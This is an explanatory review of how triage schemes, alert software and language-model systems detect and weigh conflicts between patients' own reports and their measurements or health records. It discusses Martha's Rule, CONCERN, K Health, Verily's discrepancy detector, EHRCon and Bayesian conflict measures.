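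Most of this evidence compares measurements with a relative's worry, not with the patient's own report. The daily question to patients is closer to self-report. It prompted 448 of the deterioration calls, and 80% of those led to a transfer or another change in treatment. However, the published tables don't show how many of these patients had a normal score.

The share of calls that relate to deterioration has fallen as the scheme has grown. Subtracting the successive totals gives three periods:

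| Period | Calls | Related to acute deterioration | Deterioration calls per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to May 2025 | 4,214 | 46% | 217 |
| June 2025 to March 2026 | 9,267 | 26% | 239 |
| April to July 2026 | 5,696 | 23% | 331 |

Part of the drop may come from changes in June 2025 to how hospitals record outcomes, and more hospitals joined that August. But we would also expect a drop as more people learn that they can call. Reviewers find more deteriorating patients each month, and they answer more calls for each one.

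Some of the other calls were still useful. Up to March 2026, 37% of them raised a different clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication, and another 37% were about poor communication. Calls are also rare, with 1,180 in March 2026 compared with roughly 1.5 million hospital admissions a month. Martha's mother, Merope Mills, said in an NHS England statement (2026) that the process "is not being overused".

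Underuse may be the bigger problem. In a September 2025 survey of 2,047 people, only 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with a higher education were four times as likely to know of it. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that the researchers also identified barriers for people who are isolated, have cognitive impairments or struggle with the language. These patients may also find it hardest to make staff listen.

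In June 2026 the government extended Martha's Rule beyond ordinary wards to all maternity services, and emergency departments are due to have it by March 2028. The evidence for emergency departments is still limited, since a pilot in seven hospital trusts produced only 69 calls in eight months, according to LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England*.

### Symptom alerts after surgery

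A patient recovering at home has no nurse to take her blood pressure, so monitoring software may have only her self-report. *Developing a real-time electronic symptom monitoring system for patients after discharge* (Avery, Richards et al., 2019) describes such a system for patients who had major abdominal surgery, mostly for cancer, at a Bristol hospital. Patients answered 35 questions online, twice in the first week and then weekly for eight weeks.

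The software sorts the answers into three levels. Level 1 gives advice on managing an expected symptom. Level 2 tells the patient to contact a health professional that day if the symptom is new or unreported. Level 3 tells her to do so immediately and also emails the specialist nurses. For breathlessness, the final thresholds were:

| How short of breath in the past week | Only when active | Also at rest |
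|---|---|---|
| A little | No action | Level 2 |
| Quite a bit | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Very much | Level 2 | Level 3 |

An early version didn't ask about rest. Interviews with patients then showed that some were reporting severe breathlessness that was normal for their stage of recovery, because it came on only when they exerted themselves. The team added the follow-up question to separate the two. They made other corrections of the same sort:

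- Patients often reported problems that had already gone away, so the software now asks whether certain symptoms are current.
- The scoring had combined itching with yellow skin, so an itch from an allergy could set off a jaundice alert. The team separated the two and added a question about known causes of itching.
- Severe pain is common just after discharge but worrying six weeks later. It now triggers level 2 at most in the first two weeks and level 3 from the third.

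Avery and colleagues checked the thresholds on 27 patients who had reported significant symptoms. They compared the action the software would have triggered with the advice nurses had given the same patients by phone, and with later events such as readmission. Whenever the software's action differed from the nurse's advice, the team discussed the case and changed the algorithm if necessary. This is a sensible way to find bad rules, but 27 patients is a small sample, and the team used the same patients to adjust the thresholds and to test them. They therefore can't say how often the final version would miss a complication or raise a false alarm in new patients.

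There is better evidence that acting on self-report can help. In an American randomised trial led by Basch, 766 people having chemotherapy either received usual care or reported their symptoms online. Severe or worsening symptoms triggered an email to a nurse. Those who reported online lived longer, though the trial was run at a single centre. Neither system can do much for a patient whose disease causes no symptoms.

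### CONCERN and the nurses who disagreed with it

CONCERN is a machine-learning score that uses nurses' documentation to estimate which hospital patients are likely to deteriorate. Worried nurses tend to check vital signs more often, write more comments and choose different words, so the software looks for these patterns, along with how staff give medication. It then shows a green, yellow or red circle beside the patient's name. What the patient says can affect the score only through a nurse's notes or behaviour.

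Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 clinicians (eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant) who had worked with CONCERN at two American hospitals. They mostly judged the score's accuracy by whether it matched their own impression of the patient. One nurse said a green circle beside a patient she was worried about could weaken her trust in the system. Another had spent all day with a patient and wondered why the circle wasn't red, but she still looked at the scores at the start of each shift.

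False alarms bothered some clinicians less. One physician described a yellow circle that appeared only because the patient needed a lot of documentation for unrelated reasons, but still found it useful as a prompt to check what had been going on. Clinicians who treated the score as one piece of information among several were generally less troubled by a disagreement than those who would have relied on it for decisions.

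Some nurses also responded by changing what they wrote. One said she tried to include things that would affect the score, and when it still didn't reflect her concern, she wondered whether she was filling in the notes wrongly. This undermines the score, which depends on nurses documenting as they normally would. It also makes agreement between nurse and score less informative, because if a nurse writes more to turn the circle red, a red circle doesn't independently support her concern.

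The same problem exists in a milder form even when nurses don't adjust their notes. A nurse's worry and a CONCERN score are partly the same evidence, so a doctor who counts both as separate reasons to act will overestimate the risk. A green circle is weak evidence against a nurse's concern, because she may not have written it down yet. Several clinicians pointed out that documentation lags when a patient deteriorates quickly.

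Schwartz and colleagues saw no sign that the clinicians relied too much on the score, an error called automation bias. But participants knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, most had used the system for only a few months, and none worked in intensive care. The study also relied on what participants said about their reactions and didn't measure what they did for their patients.

### Withholding a recommendation

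K Health's software handles uncertainty differently. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in the United States, it asks patients about 25 questions by chat in five minutes and combines the answers with their medical records. It then gives the physician, who sees every patient by video, suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals.

The software also estimates the probability that the patient needs an emergency department. If that probability is in an intermediate range, the software only suggests considering an emergency referral. This happened in 133 of 639 visits with complete records, or about one in five. It counts as abstaining here, although the physician would have decided the case either way.

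Checking for an intermediate probability doesn't test for contradiction. A system with a rule like K Health's could easily treat the hypothetical breathless patient, who has a 4.5% probability of serious illness, as low-risk and give its usual recommendations. It would also withhold recommendations from someone whose symptoms were consistent but moderately concerning.

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 of the visits in which the software made recommendations. Expert physicians rated the software's advice optimal in 77.1% of these visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. The experts rated 2.8% of the software's recommendations and 4.6% of the treating physicians' decisions as potentially harmful.

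These results exclude the one visit in five where the software withheld its advice, so they don't show how well it would have done on the patients who were hardest for it to assess, or how well the physicians handled those patients. K Health paid for the study, its employees helped rate the cases, and the raters knew which advice came from the software. The treating physicians had to scroll down to see the recommendations, and nobody knows how many did.

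The raters gave reasons in 111 cases where the software and the physician differed and at least one had done badly. The software did better in 71 of them, often because the physician had skipped a test or departed from guidelines. The physicians did better in the other 40. In about seven of those (6.2% of the 111), the reason was that they had dealt better with a patient's changing or inconsistent account. For example, some patients gave contradictory answers about shortness of breath or mentioned a recent covid infection only during the video visit.

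These contradictions are between two self-reports, not between self-report and measurement. The comparison also favored the physicians, because the software made its recommendations before the video visit and never received the second account. The finding is still relevant to when a system should defer, because a recommendation can be reasonable when the software makes it and wrong ten minutes later. The system then has to either take in the new answer or withdraw its earlier advice.

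Zeltzer and colleagues also conclude that the software was better at spotting red flags, but the difference amounts to one or two patients. Raters faulted physicians for overlooking red flags or risk factors in 4.4% of the 111 cases and the software in 3.1%. The gap was wider for missed in-person referrals, at 15.2% for physicians and 5.9% for the software. But the most common reason for preferring the physician was that the software had sent a patient to the emergency department unnecessarily.

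### When the decision is about treatment

Few experiments have given clinicians a direct conflict between a patient's self-report and a measuring device. Timotijevic, Hodgkins and colleagues did so in *Designing a mHealth clinical decision support system for Parkinson's disease* (2020). They asked 18 prescribing clinicians in Greece, Italy, Slovenia and the UK to each read 15 descriptions of invented patients with the disease. In one, Mr Briggs says he is falling more often, but a sensor in his shoe has recorded fewer falls.

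Each of the 15 descriptions gave the clinicians a self-report alone, device data alone, or both, either in agreement or in conflict. Six contained a conflict. In three of those the patient reported decline, and in the other three the device recorded it. After each description, the clinicians rated how likely they were to change the patient's care plan and how confident they were in that answer.

The clinicians were about equally likely to change the plan when only the patient or only the device indicated decline, and more likely when both did. They were less likely to change it when the two sources conflicted than with either source alone, and they were also least confident then. Timotijevic and colleagues infer that clinicians find the two kinds of evidence equally useful and trustworthy. But with only 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference for one of them,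 and clinicians may behave differently with a real patient.

In this study a reassuring source partly cancelled a worrying one. This seems to contradict triage and Martha's Rule, probably because the clinicians were making a different kind of decision. A triage nurse or a Martha's Rule caller asks for somebody to look at the patient, which uses few resources and does little harm if the patient turns out to be fine. Changing Parkinson's drugs can cause side effects, and the decision can usually wait. Conflicting evidence can therefore be a reason both to examine a patient sooner and to hold off on new treatment. The study can't show whether the clinicians would have examined the patient sooner, since a low rating could mean "phone him tomorrow" or "see him in six months".

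### The cost in false alarms

Where the decision is whether to look more closely, then, either source can usually raise the urgency, and one reassuring source rarely cancels the other. The invented figures for breathlessness and oximetry show what this costs. Of 10,000 patients, 500 are seriously ill, and a clinic could choose whom to review in four ways:

| Who gets a review | Seriously ill patients found | Other patients reviewed |
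|---|---|---|
| Anyone who reports breathlessness | 300 | 1,900 |
| Anyone with a low reading | 365 | 950 |
| Anyone with either | 446 | 2,660 |
| Only those with both | 219 | 190 |

Reviewing anyone with either finding catches the most illness. Compared with acting on low readings alone, it finds 81 more seriously ill patients, but staff also review 1,710 more people who aren't seriously ill, about 21 for each extra patient found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss an illness than to review someone unnecessarily. Each further source that can raise an alarm by itself adds both more detected illness and more unnecessary reviews.

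The calculation doesn't account for staff responding less carefully as alarms accumulate, which often happens with software alerts. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed studies of warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes, for example because two drugs interact. Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many overrides are correct, such as when a patient has taken the two drugs together for years without trouble. But people who dismiss dozens of irrelevant warnings a day start to dismiss the important ones too, a problem known as *alert fatigue*.

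One remedy is to avoid interrupting staff with weaker alarms. CONCERN shows a coloured circle that clinicians can ignore without clicking anything. The Bristol system emails the nurses only at level 3. At level 2, it leaves the patient to decide whether to phone about a symptom, which saves the nurses a lot of emails but gives that decision to someone who has just had major surgery.

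## Detecting a contradiction

The Bristol system had only the patient's answers, so it had nothing to compare them with. Software that also has a health record and recent test results can look for contradictions, but first it has to match the entries that concern the same thing. Patients don't use the same terms as laboratory reports, and they rarely give exact dates.

### The four steps

Suppose a woman with diabetes types "my sugars have been fine lately" into a health app. Her record contains a high HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months. To detect the conflict and respond sensibly, a system has to do four things:

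1. Extract the claim. Here the patient reports normal blood sugar over a recent but vague period.
2. Match the claim to the relevant data. The software has to connect "sugars" with HbA1c and find a result from the right time. A high result from last week conflicts with her claim, but one from two years ago doesn't.
3. Classify the pair. The claim and the result may agree, contradict each other or do neither.
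4. Grade the severity. If a patient misremembers the year of a sprained ankle, the correction can wait. If he denies a documented penicillin allergy just before a doctor prescribes penicillin, it can't.

Errors build up from step to step. If each of the first three steps works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the system detects only 73% of contradictions. Mistakes in the first step are especially harmful because the later steps never receive a claim that the first one dropped.

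Fixed rules are the simplest way to classify a pair. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes rules for checking a summary against the health record. A negation rule, for example, rejects the statement that doctors prescribed no antibiotics if the record lists three days of intravenous antibiotics. Other rules compare numbers, check the order and duration of events, or detect mutually exclusive statements. Plausibility rules can also catch errors in a single value, such as a body temperature of 73°C, which is probably a mistyped 37.

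*Natural-language inference* is more flexible because it doesn't need a hand-written rule for each topic. A model receives two texts and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. If the record describes a man as a lifelong non-smoker, his statement "I gave up cigarettes in 2019" contradicts it, while "I cough in the mornings" neither follows from it nor contradicts it.

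But the method compares what the texts mean, and many medical conflicts aren't conflicts of meaning. A strict classifier would label "I'm breathless" and "oxygen saturation 97%" as "neither", because both can be true. Detecting that kind of conflict takes medical knowledge. The "neither" label also covers both irrelevant remarks and important facts missing from the record, which require very different responses.

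### Verily's two stores

*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers all four steps. The team built it at Verily, an American health technology company, to run in the background of chatbots that talk to the same patient for weeks or months.

Chatbots with long-term memory usually replace an old fact when the user states a new one. This is fine for a favourite restaurant, but if a patient says she has stopped her blood pressure tablets, overwriting her medication list would remove the evidence that she and her doctor disagree about what she should be taking. Verily's system avoids this by storing what the patient has said separately from her health record, which the chatbot can read but not change.

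After each message from the patient, a language model extracts anything worth remembering and adds, updates or deletes entries in the first store. A second step compares each new or changed entry with a summary of the record. The summary lists her conditions, medications and allergies, and the latest value of each relevant test. Because it leaves out earlier values, the system can't follow Martin and colleagues' advice to give more weight to trends than to single oximeter readings.

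The second step, also a language model, puts each entry into one of four classes:

- *Agreement* means that the patient's statement fits the record.
- *Contradiction* means that the statement directly conflicts with the record, for example when a patient denies a documented allergy.
- *Gap* means that the patient reports something medically important that the record lacks, such as a new symptom or a supplement she buys herself.
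- *No clinical relevance* covers everything else, such as step goals and daily routines.

The boundary between the second and third classes is blurry. If a patient says her anaemia cleared up years ago but the record still lists it as active, Verily's instructions classify this as a gap. Under the definition used here, it is a contradiction because her statement and the record can't both be right.

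For each contradiction or gap, the system names the record entries involved and grades the severity as low, medium or high. It sets a separate yes-or-no flag for immediate danger. If a patient takes half her prescribed dose, the system might grade the contradiction as medium and still set the flag, because ignoring it could quickly harm her.

The model is instructed that older records may be out of date, and each entry includes its date where available, but the system has no formula for weighting records by age. The model is meant to give a two-year-old medication list less weight than a recent one, but still rely on an old allergy entry, because allergies tend to last. This is sensible, but Pugh and colleagues didn't test separately whether the model does it consistently.

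### How the test worked

Real coaching conversations contain few medical contradictions, so Pugh and colleagues combined real sessions with invented ones. They divided text messages between 26 patients and their human health coaches into 432 sessions. They didn't have these patients' health records, so they generated fictional ones to match what the messages suggested about each patient. A language model then wrote 243 more sessions, each with a deliberate discrepancy between the patient's words and the fictional record, for a total of 675.

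Every designed discrepancy involves a simulated patient and a simulated record. The researchers ran the comparison step twice. They first gave the system a correct list of what the patient had said, then made the system extract the list itself.

| Result | Correct statements supplied | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies detected | 84.4% | 70.8% |
| Safety-critical discrepancies detected | 86.7% | 75.9% |
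| Detected, with an expected record entry cited | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| Severity grade exactly right | 28.0% | 25.5% |

The full system detected 13.6 percentage points fewer discrepancies. Pugh and colleagues traced this loss, which they call an error cascade, to the extraction step. In one session, a patient was considering a peanut butter bar and added, "I'm not allergic to anything major," but the fictional record listed a peanut allergy. The extraction step stored only that the patient might have a snack such as a protein bar on walks, so the comparison step classed the entry as a routine preference. Ten safety-critical discrepancies disappeared in similar ways.

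Extraction also got worse as conversations got longer, but the comparison step did not. This is probably because the system keeps merging new information into old entries, and each merge risks losing the name of a drug. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to follow patients for months.

Most of the test had little to do with measurements. The most relevant scenarios are the 28 that involved observations, a category that includes laboratory results and vital signs. The system detected the contradiction in 82.1% of these when given the correct statements, but in only 57.1% when it had to extract the statements itself, a much larger drop than the average. With so few scenarios, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

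The headline figure also counts a discrepancy as detected whether the system labels it a contradiction or a gap, so it doesn't show how well the system can tell a conflict from missing information. In the first run, the system classed only 29 of the 205 discrepancies it detected as contradictions and the other 176 as gaps.

Similarly, the 86.7% for safety-critical cases is the share in which the system noticed any discrepancy, not the share in which it set the danger flag correctly. The severity grades were poor. The designers labelled 119 of the 243 scenarios as low severity, so a system that detected everything and always answered "low" would have matched 49% of the labels. Verily's system matched 28.0%. Most of its wrong grades were only one level off, which isn't very reassuring on a three-level scale.

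A language model assigned those severity and safety labels when it wrote the scenarios, and no clinician checked them. Two practitioners with clinical backgrounds reviewed a sample of the extracted statements and found them accurate, but their review didn't cover whether the discrepancies were dangerous. The study tested detection, but not what a chatbot should say to the patient, whether a clinician would respond to the alert, or whether anyone would be better off.

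When the researchers replaced GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with the newer GPT-5.4, detection fell from 84.4% to 73.3% in the first run and from 70.8% to 56.4% in the full system. GPT-5.4 made fewer errors in what it stored, but it flagged discrepancies less readily. Although different instructions might fix this, a hospital can't assume that a model upgrade will preserve its detection rate.

### False alarms

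All 243 invented sessions contained a discrepancy, so a system that raised an alert every time would have scored 100% on them. The only evidence about false alarms comes from the 432 real sessions. The system made 1,124 comparisons from these, found no contradictions, and classed 16.6% of the statements as gaps.

Pugh and colleagues take the absence of contradictions as evidence that the system doesn't invent them. This evidence is limited because the real patients talked mostly about walking and step goals, which gave the system few opportunities to invent one. The gaps are harder to interpret. The researchers found that they reflected genuine medical content, such as symptoms and changes in medication, but the records were fictional, so a drug that a real patient mentioned could easily be missing from them. With the patients' actual records, some of these gaps would probably disappear and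 some real contradictions might appear.

To estimate how many alerts would be correct in practice, suppose that patients make 1,000 statements and 2% of them, or 20, are discrepant. A system with 84% sensitivity detects about 17 of these. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 980 statements, it produces 49 false alerts. Only about a quarter of its alerts are then correct, even though it detects most of the discrepancies. Both the 2% and the 5% are assumptions, and they matter a lot:

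| Discrepant statements | False alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| 2% | 1% | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| 2% | 15% | 17 | 147 | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 84 | 45 | 65% |

An alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.05, or about 17, which is strong evidence by medical standards. But discrepancies are so rare in the first row that, by Bayes' rule, most alerts are still wrong. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% helps far more than perfect sensitivity would, which would add only three correct alerts.

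Staff who receive three false alerts for every correct one may well start ignoring alerts, as doctors do with drug warnings. One remedy is to alert a clinician only about serious discrepancies and have the chatbot ask the patient about the rest. This requires a reliable way to grade severity, which Verily's system doesn't yet have.

### Checking notes against tables

Researchers have studied a related problem for longer, using real hospital records. Information stored in tables, such as laboratory results and prescriptions, often disagrees with the notes that doctors and nurses write. These studies include real measurements, but the text comes from clinicians, so they don't test patients' own accounts of their symptoms.

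For *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), trained annotators compared 105 notes from intensive care patients in Boston with the hospital's tables. They checked 4,101 items, such as a white blood cell count or an antibiotic dose, and 1,168 (28%) didn't match. They labelled each item only "consistent" or "inconsistent", because either the note or the table could be wrong. This is better than assuming the table is correct, and it would suit patients' statements too.

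The annotators also had to decide how closely times must match. If a note gave an exact time, the table had to contain the event at that time. If it used a phrase such as "shortly after admission", they accepted any entry from the day before to the day after. If a discharge summary gave no time, they searched the entries for the whole hospital stay.

Time was involved in 56% of the discrepancies, and in 58% of those, or about a third of the total, the note and the table were exactly one hour apart. The researchers suspect the record software may cause these one-hour differences. The time gap a system ignores has to depend on the type of measurement. Ignoring one-hour gaps would remove these discrepancies, but it would be a mistake for troponin, because doctors deliberately compare samples taken an hour apart.

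The accompanying software, which used language models to break the task into eight stages, correctly found and labelled at most 61% of the items. This rose to 76% on a quarter of the notes when Kwon and colleagues supplied the correct items to check, to 82% when they also supplied the right tables and types of time expression, and to 93% when they supplied the note's contents already converted into table form. As in Verily's test, converting free text into a comparable form was much harder than the final comparison.

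EHRCon covered only numbers and simple events, but much of what clinicians write is interpretation. A note may mention anaemia when the table contains only a haemoglobin level, or describe a patient as improving when the table contains two days of readings. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, includes these harder cases. Of its 8,042 items, also drawn from 105 notes, 27% are inconsistent.

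Their new system, EHR-Inspector, first divides a note into sections and works out the dates. It removes past history and future plans, since a table of current results can't confirm either. A language model then searches the tables for evidence about each remaining item, and can request, for example, all haemoglobin results from a certain period. The comparison below used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models tested, and accepted any medically reasonable match. *Recall* here is the share of all items that the system found and labelled correctly, and *precision* is the share of the items it picked out that it labelled correctly.

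| Type of note | EHR-Inspector recall | EHR-Inspector precision | Earlier system recall | Earlier system precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 77% | 72% | 49% | 65% |
| Physician's note | 80% | 72% | 28% | 36% |
| Nursing note | 73% | 72% | 38% | 64% |

This is a large improvement, but EHR-Inspector's recall of 73 to 80% includes items on which the note and the table agree, and those make up 73% of the total. Software that found every item and labelled them all "consistent" would get a recall of about 73% without detecting any inconsistencies. The figures therefore don't show what share of inconsistencies EHR-Inspector catches, and they aren't comparable with Verily's 84.4%, which is a share of discrepancies.

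In 49% of the inconsistencies, the tables contained nothing to support the note. The rest were direct conflicts over a time, value or other detail. Missing support was more common in nursing notes, perhaps because much of what a nurse observes at the bedside is never entered in a table. A system that treated every missing entry as a contradiction would often challenge nurses who were right, and probably patients too.

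Kwon and colleagues also sampled EHR-Inspector's errors with each of the four models. The most common error with every model was reaching a conclusion before gathering enough evidence. A person can make the same mistake, for example by finding Monday's normal haemoglobin and not looking for Wednesday's. MedGemma, which Google trained specifically for medicine, did worse than two of the three general-purpose models on discharge summaries and physicians' notes, so medical training alone doesn't solve the problem.

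Patients' own words would probably be even harder to check against tables than clinicians' notes, which usually have a date and share much of the tables' vocabulary. A patient who says "My sugars have been fine lately" gives no specific date and doesn't use the tables' terms.

### Contradictions within a patient's account

Patients can also contradict themselves, as some K Health patients did between the chat and the video visit. Verily's system compares each statement with the record but not with the patient's earlier statements, so it isn't designed to catch these contradictions.

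Shen, Wu and Yu (2025), in *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models*, tested four language models on 20 invented patient statements, four of which were about contradictions. (The title compares models that struggle with rambling patients to a fatty liver.) Two doctors scored each answer from 0 (best) to 4.

| The patient believes | The patient also reports | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | DeepSeek 3.1 | Qwen3-Max |
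|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her diabetes is well controlled | Hunger at night, blurred vision, itching | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| His blood pressure is well controlled | Dizziness on waking, snoring, pauses in breathing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| He has gastritis, and medicine helps | Food sticking in his throat, weight loss | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He has a harmless cough | A swollen leg after a long flight, tiredness on stairs | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

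None of these is a literal contradiction. A person can have both a harmless cough and a swollen leg. Seeing the conflict requires knowing that a long flight can cause a blood clot in the leg, and that a clot that travels to the lungs can cause coughing and breathlessness.

GPT-4o scored lowest of the four models, but a model could lose points either for missing the contradiction or for writing too much. GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek all identified the central conflict in all four statements. On the gastritis statement, GPT-4o pointed out that trouble swallowing and weight loss suggested a tumour or a narrowing, and that the patient was underestimating these symptoms. It got a 3 because the answer was long and repetitive, but Shen and colleagues describe the answer in their main text as failing to give an urgent warning.

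This is weak evidence that the models can detect contradictions in practice. The test used only four statements, all of which contained a contradiction, and the models were told to look for one. A model that finds a problem in every patient's story would have done just as well. A fairer test would include consistent statements and ask only for a diagnosis, which would also show whether a model mentions the conflict or simply relies on one side of it.

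The statements also contain no measurements. The second patient says his home readings are around 130/80, but this is his report of what the device showed. To check it, a system would need the readings themselves, preferably including some taken at night, when pauses in breathing can raise blood pressure.

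## Combining evidence that points in opposite directions

After a system detects a contradiction, it still has to estimate how likely the patient is to be ill. For the breathless patient, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 4.5%, just below the 5% she started with. Kjærulff (2005), in *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*, explains more generally that observations favouring opposing hypotheses can cancel each other out.

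Logarithms make the cancellation easier to see because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 2, one point of evidence doubles the odds of serious illness and minus one point halves them. The table also includes an invented patient whose only finding is slightly reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9.

| Patient | Evidence for illness | Evidence against | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
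| No findings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
| One weak finding | 0 | −0.152 | −0.152 | 4.5% |
| Breathless, normal reading | +1.585 | −1.737 | −0.152 | 4.5% |

The last two patients have the same probability, but only the breathless patient's probability would change much if a finding turned out to be wrong. A system can preserve this difference with little extra storage by recording the evidence for and against the diagnosis separately, as well as the sum.

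### Allowing for unreliable sources

The oximeter's likelihood ratio of 0.3 is based on 27% of seriously ill patients getting a normal reading. Suppose the figure is 54% in some group, because the device reads too high on dark skin. The ratio becomes 0.54/0.90 = 0.6, and the breathless patient's probability of serious illness rises from 4.5% to 8.7%.

Designers may not know the exact error rate for a group, but they may be able to estimate how often a source fails completely. Suppose a faulty oximeter always shows a normal value, whatever the patient's oxygen level, and that this happens with probability *f*. The likelihood ratio of a normal reading is then:

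$$LR = \frac{(1-f) \times 0.27 + f}{(1-f) \times 0.90 + f}$$

| Chance that the oximeter is faulty | Likelihood ratio | Probability of serious illness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 0.38 | 5.6% |
| 30% | 0.53 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 13.6% |

*Discounting* means reducing a source's influence to reflect its reliability. It also limits how reassuring a very accurate test can be. Even if the oximeter never missed a seriously ill patient when it worked, a 10% chance of a fault would keep the ratio at 0.1 or above. A manufacturer's accuracy figures don't account for problems such as a loose clip or a mislabelled sample, so a system that relies on them will give some results far too much weight.

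A system can discount self-report too. If the patient filled in the form in a language she reads badly, her reported breathlessness should have a likelihood ratio closer to 1. But discounting both sources only moves her probability back towards 5%, without showing which source is wrong.

A normal reading that contradicts a patient's symptoms makes a device fault much more likely only when there is strong evidence of serious illness. If the chance of a fault is 10% beforehand, a normal reading raises it to 11.3% in a patient with no other findings and to 12.0% in a patient who is breathless. Breathlessness is too weak a sign of serious illness to cast much doubt on the device. If other evidence had already made the doctor 95% sure that the patient was seriously ill, the same reading would raise the chance of a fault to 27%.

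### Sources that depend on each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes that the sources are independent, both among people who are seriously ill and among those who are not. The simplest violation is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the patient tells a chatbot that she is breathless, and the chatbot also receives a nurse's note of the same complaint. Treating these as separate findings gives a ratio of 3 × 3 = 9 and a probability of 32.1%, when the correct figure is still 13.6%. Repeated measurements can instead lead the chatbot to underestimate the risk. If a second normal reading repeats the first one's error, counting both lowers the breathless patient's probability to 1.4% instead of leaving it at 4.5%.

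Dependence between opposing findings is harder to anticipate. Severe anaemia makes breathlessness and normal oxygen saturation occur together. In many lung diseases, by contrast, the sickest patients are more breathless and have lower oxygen saturation. The mix of diseases therefore determines how many breathless, seriously ill patients have normal readings. Throughout the table, 300 of the 500 seriously ill patients are breathless and 135 have a normal reading, and only the number with both changes.

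| Breathless and seriously ill, with a normal reading | Probability of serious illness given both findings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 45 | 2.6% |
| 81 (independent) | 4.5% |
| 120 | 6.6% |
| 135 | 7.3% |

Each finding has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row, so studies that test the oximeter and the symptom question separately can't show which row is right. That requires a study that records both findings in the same patients.

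Dependent evidence doesn't always make us overconfident, though people usually assume it does. *The problem of dependency* (2025), a philosophy paper, reviews simple cases in which Bayesian analysis contradicts common assumptions about the value of independence, and concludes that intuition is a poor guide. It also argues that the full analysis can't be scaled up to common real-world situations, even in principle. In practice, there are too few patients to estimate how often each combination of findings occurs. Twenty yes-or-no findings have more than a million possible combinations, and the Leeds abdominal pain program took its frequencies from 600 earlier patients.

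A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend only on the variables pointing to it. For example, anaemia can point to breathlessness, while lung disease points to both breathlessness and the oximeter reading. The network needs far fewer probabilities than a table of every combination of values, but it represents only the dependencies that its designers thought of or found in their data.

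### The conflict measure

Calculating the probability of each disease in a Bayesian network doesn't normally reveal that two findings conflict. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a separate check. They argued that correct findings from a case the network covers should normally support one another, and so should occur together more often than unrelated findings would. For two findings *a* and *b*, their conflict measure is:

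$$\text{conf}(a,b) = \log_2 \frac{P(a)\,P(b)}{P(a,b)}$$

The numerator is how often the findings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how often the network predicts they will occur together. A positive score suggests a conflict.

Jensen's team tried the measure on part of MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. They entered a complete set of normal findings for a thumb muscle, supplied by the person who had built it. The conflict score was 23.3, which means that the findings were about ten million times less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. The team split the score into parts for different areas of the network and traced the conflict to one value, which the builder had given as 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the score was −1.5.

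The measure is much less useful for the breathless patient. In the invented figures, 22% of patients report breathlessness and 86.85% have a normal reading. If the two were unrelated, 1,911 of 10,000 patients would have both, compared with the 1,791 who actually do.

| Findings | Patients if unrelated | Actual patients | Conflict score | Probability of serious illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless, normal reading | 1,911 | 1,791 | 0.09 | 4.5% |
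| Breathless, low reading | 289 | 409 | −0.50 | 53.5% |
| Not breathless, low reading | 1,026 | 906 | 0.18 | 16.1% |
| Not breathless, normal reading | 6,774 | 6,894 | −0.03 | 0.8% |

Her score is about 0.09 (0.065 with natural logarithms), barely above zero, because breathlessness with normal oxygen is common among people who aren't seriously ill. Almost one patient in five has this combination. But 81 of those 1,791 patients are seriously ill, and someone may send them home because of the normal reading. A system that deferred to a clinician only when the conflict score was high would miss them.

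The score is more useful for catching errors in the data, such as a mistyped value or a blood sample from the wrong person. Nielsen and Jensen (2006) similarly used a conflict measure to monitor sensors in a coal-fired power station. *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 1991) helped to establish that, if the network is right, a score above *K* occurs in at most one case in 2<sup>*K*</sup>. A score above 10 should therefore occur in fewer than one case in a thousand, which gives designers a starting point for choosing a cutoff.

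A high conflict score can also come from a rare disease. Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with a burglar alarm that goes off while a seismometer in the house detects no movement, which gives a conflict score of 4.5. A flood could explain both findings, although its prior probability is only one in a thousand. Their test compares the conflict score with the logarithm of the factor by which the findings raise the probability of the proposed explanation. For a flood, that logarithm is 5.6, which is larger than 4.5, so a flood could explain the conflict. When the owner looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, the probability of a flood rises to 84%. A blood count could similarly raise the probability of anaemia in a breathless patient whose anaemia is undiagnosed.

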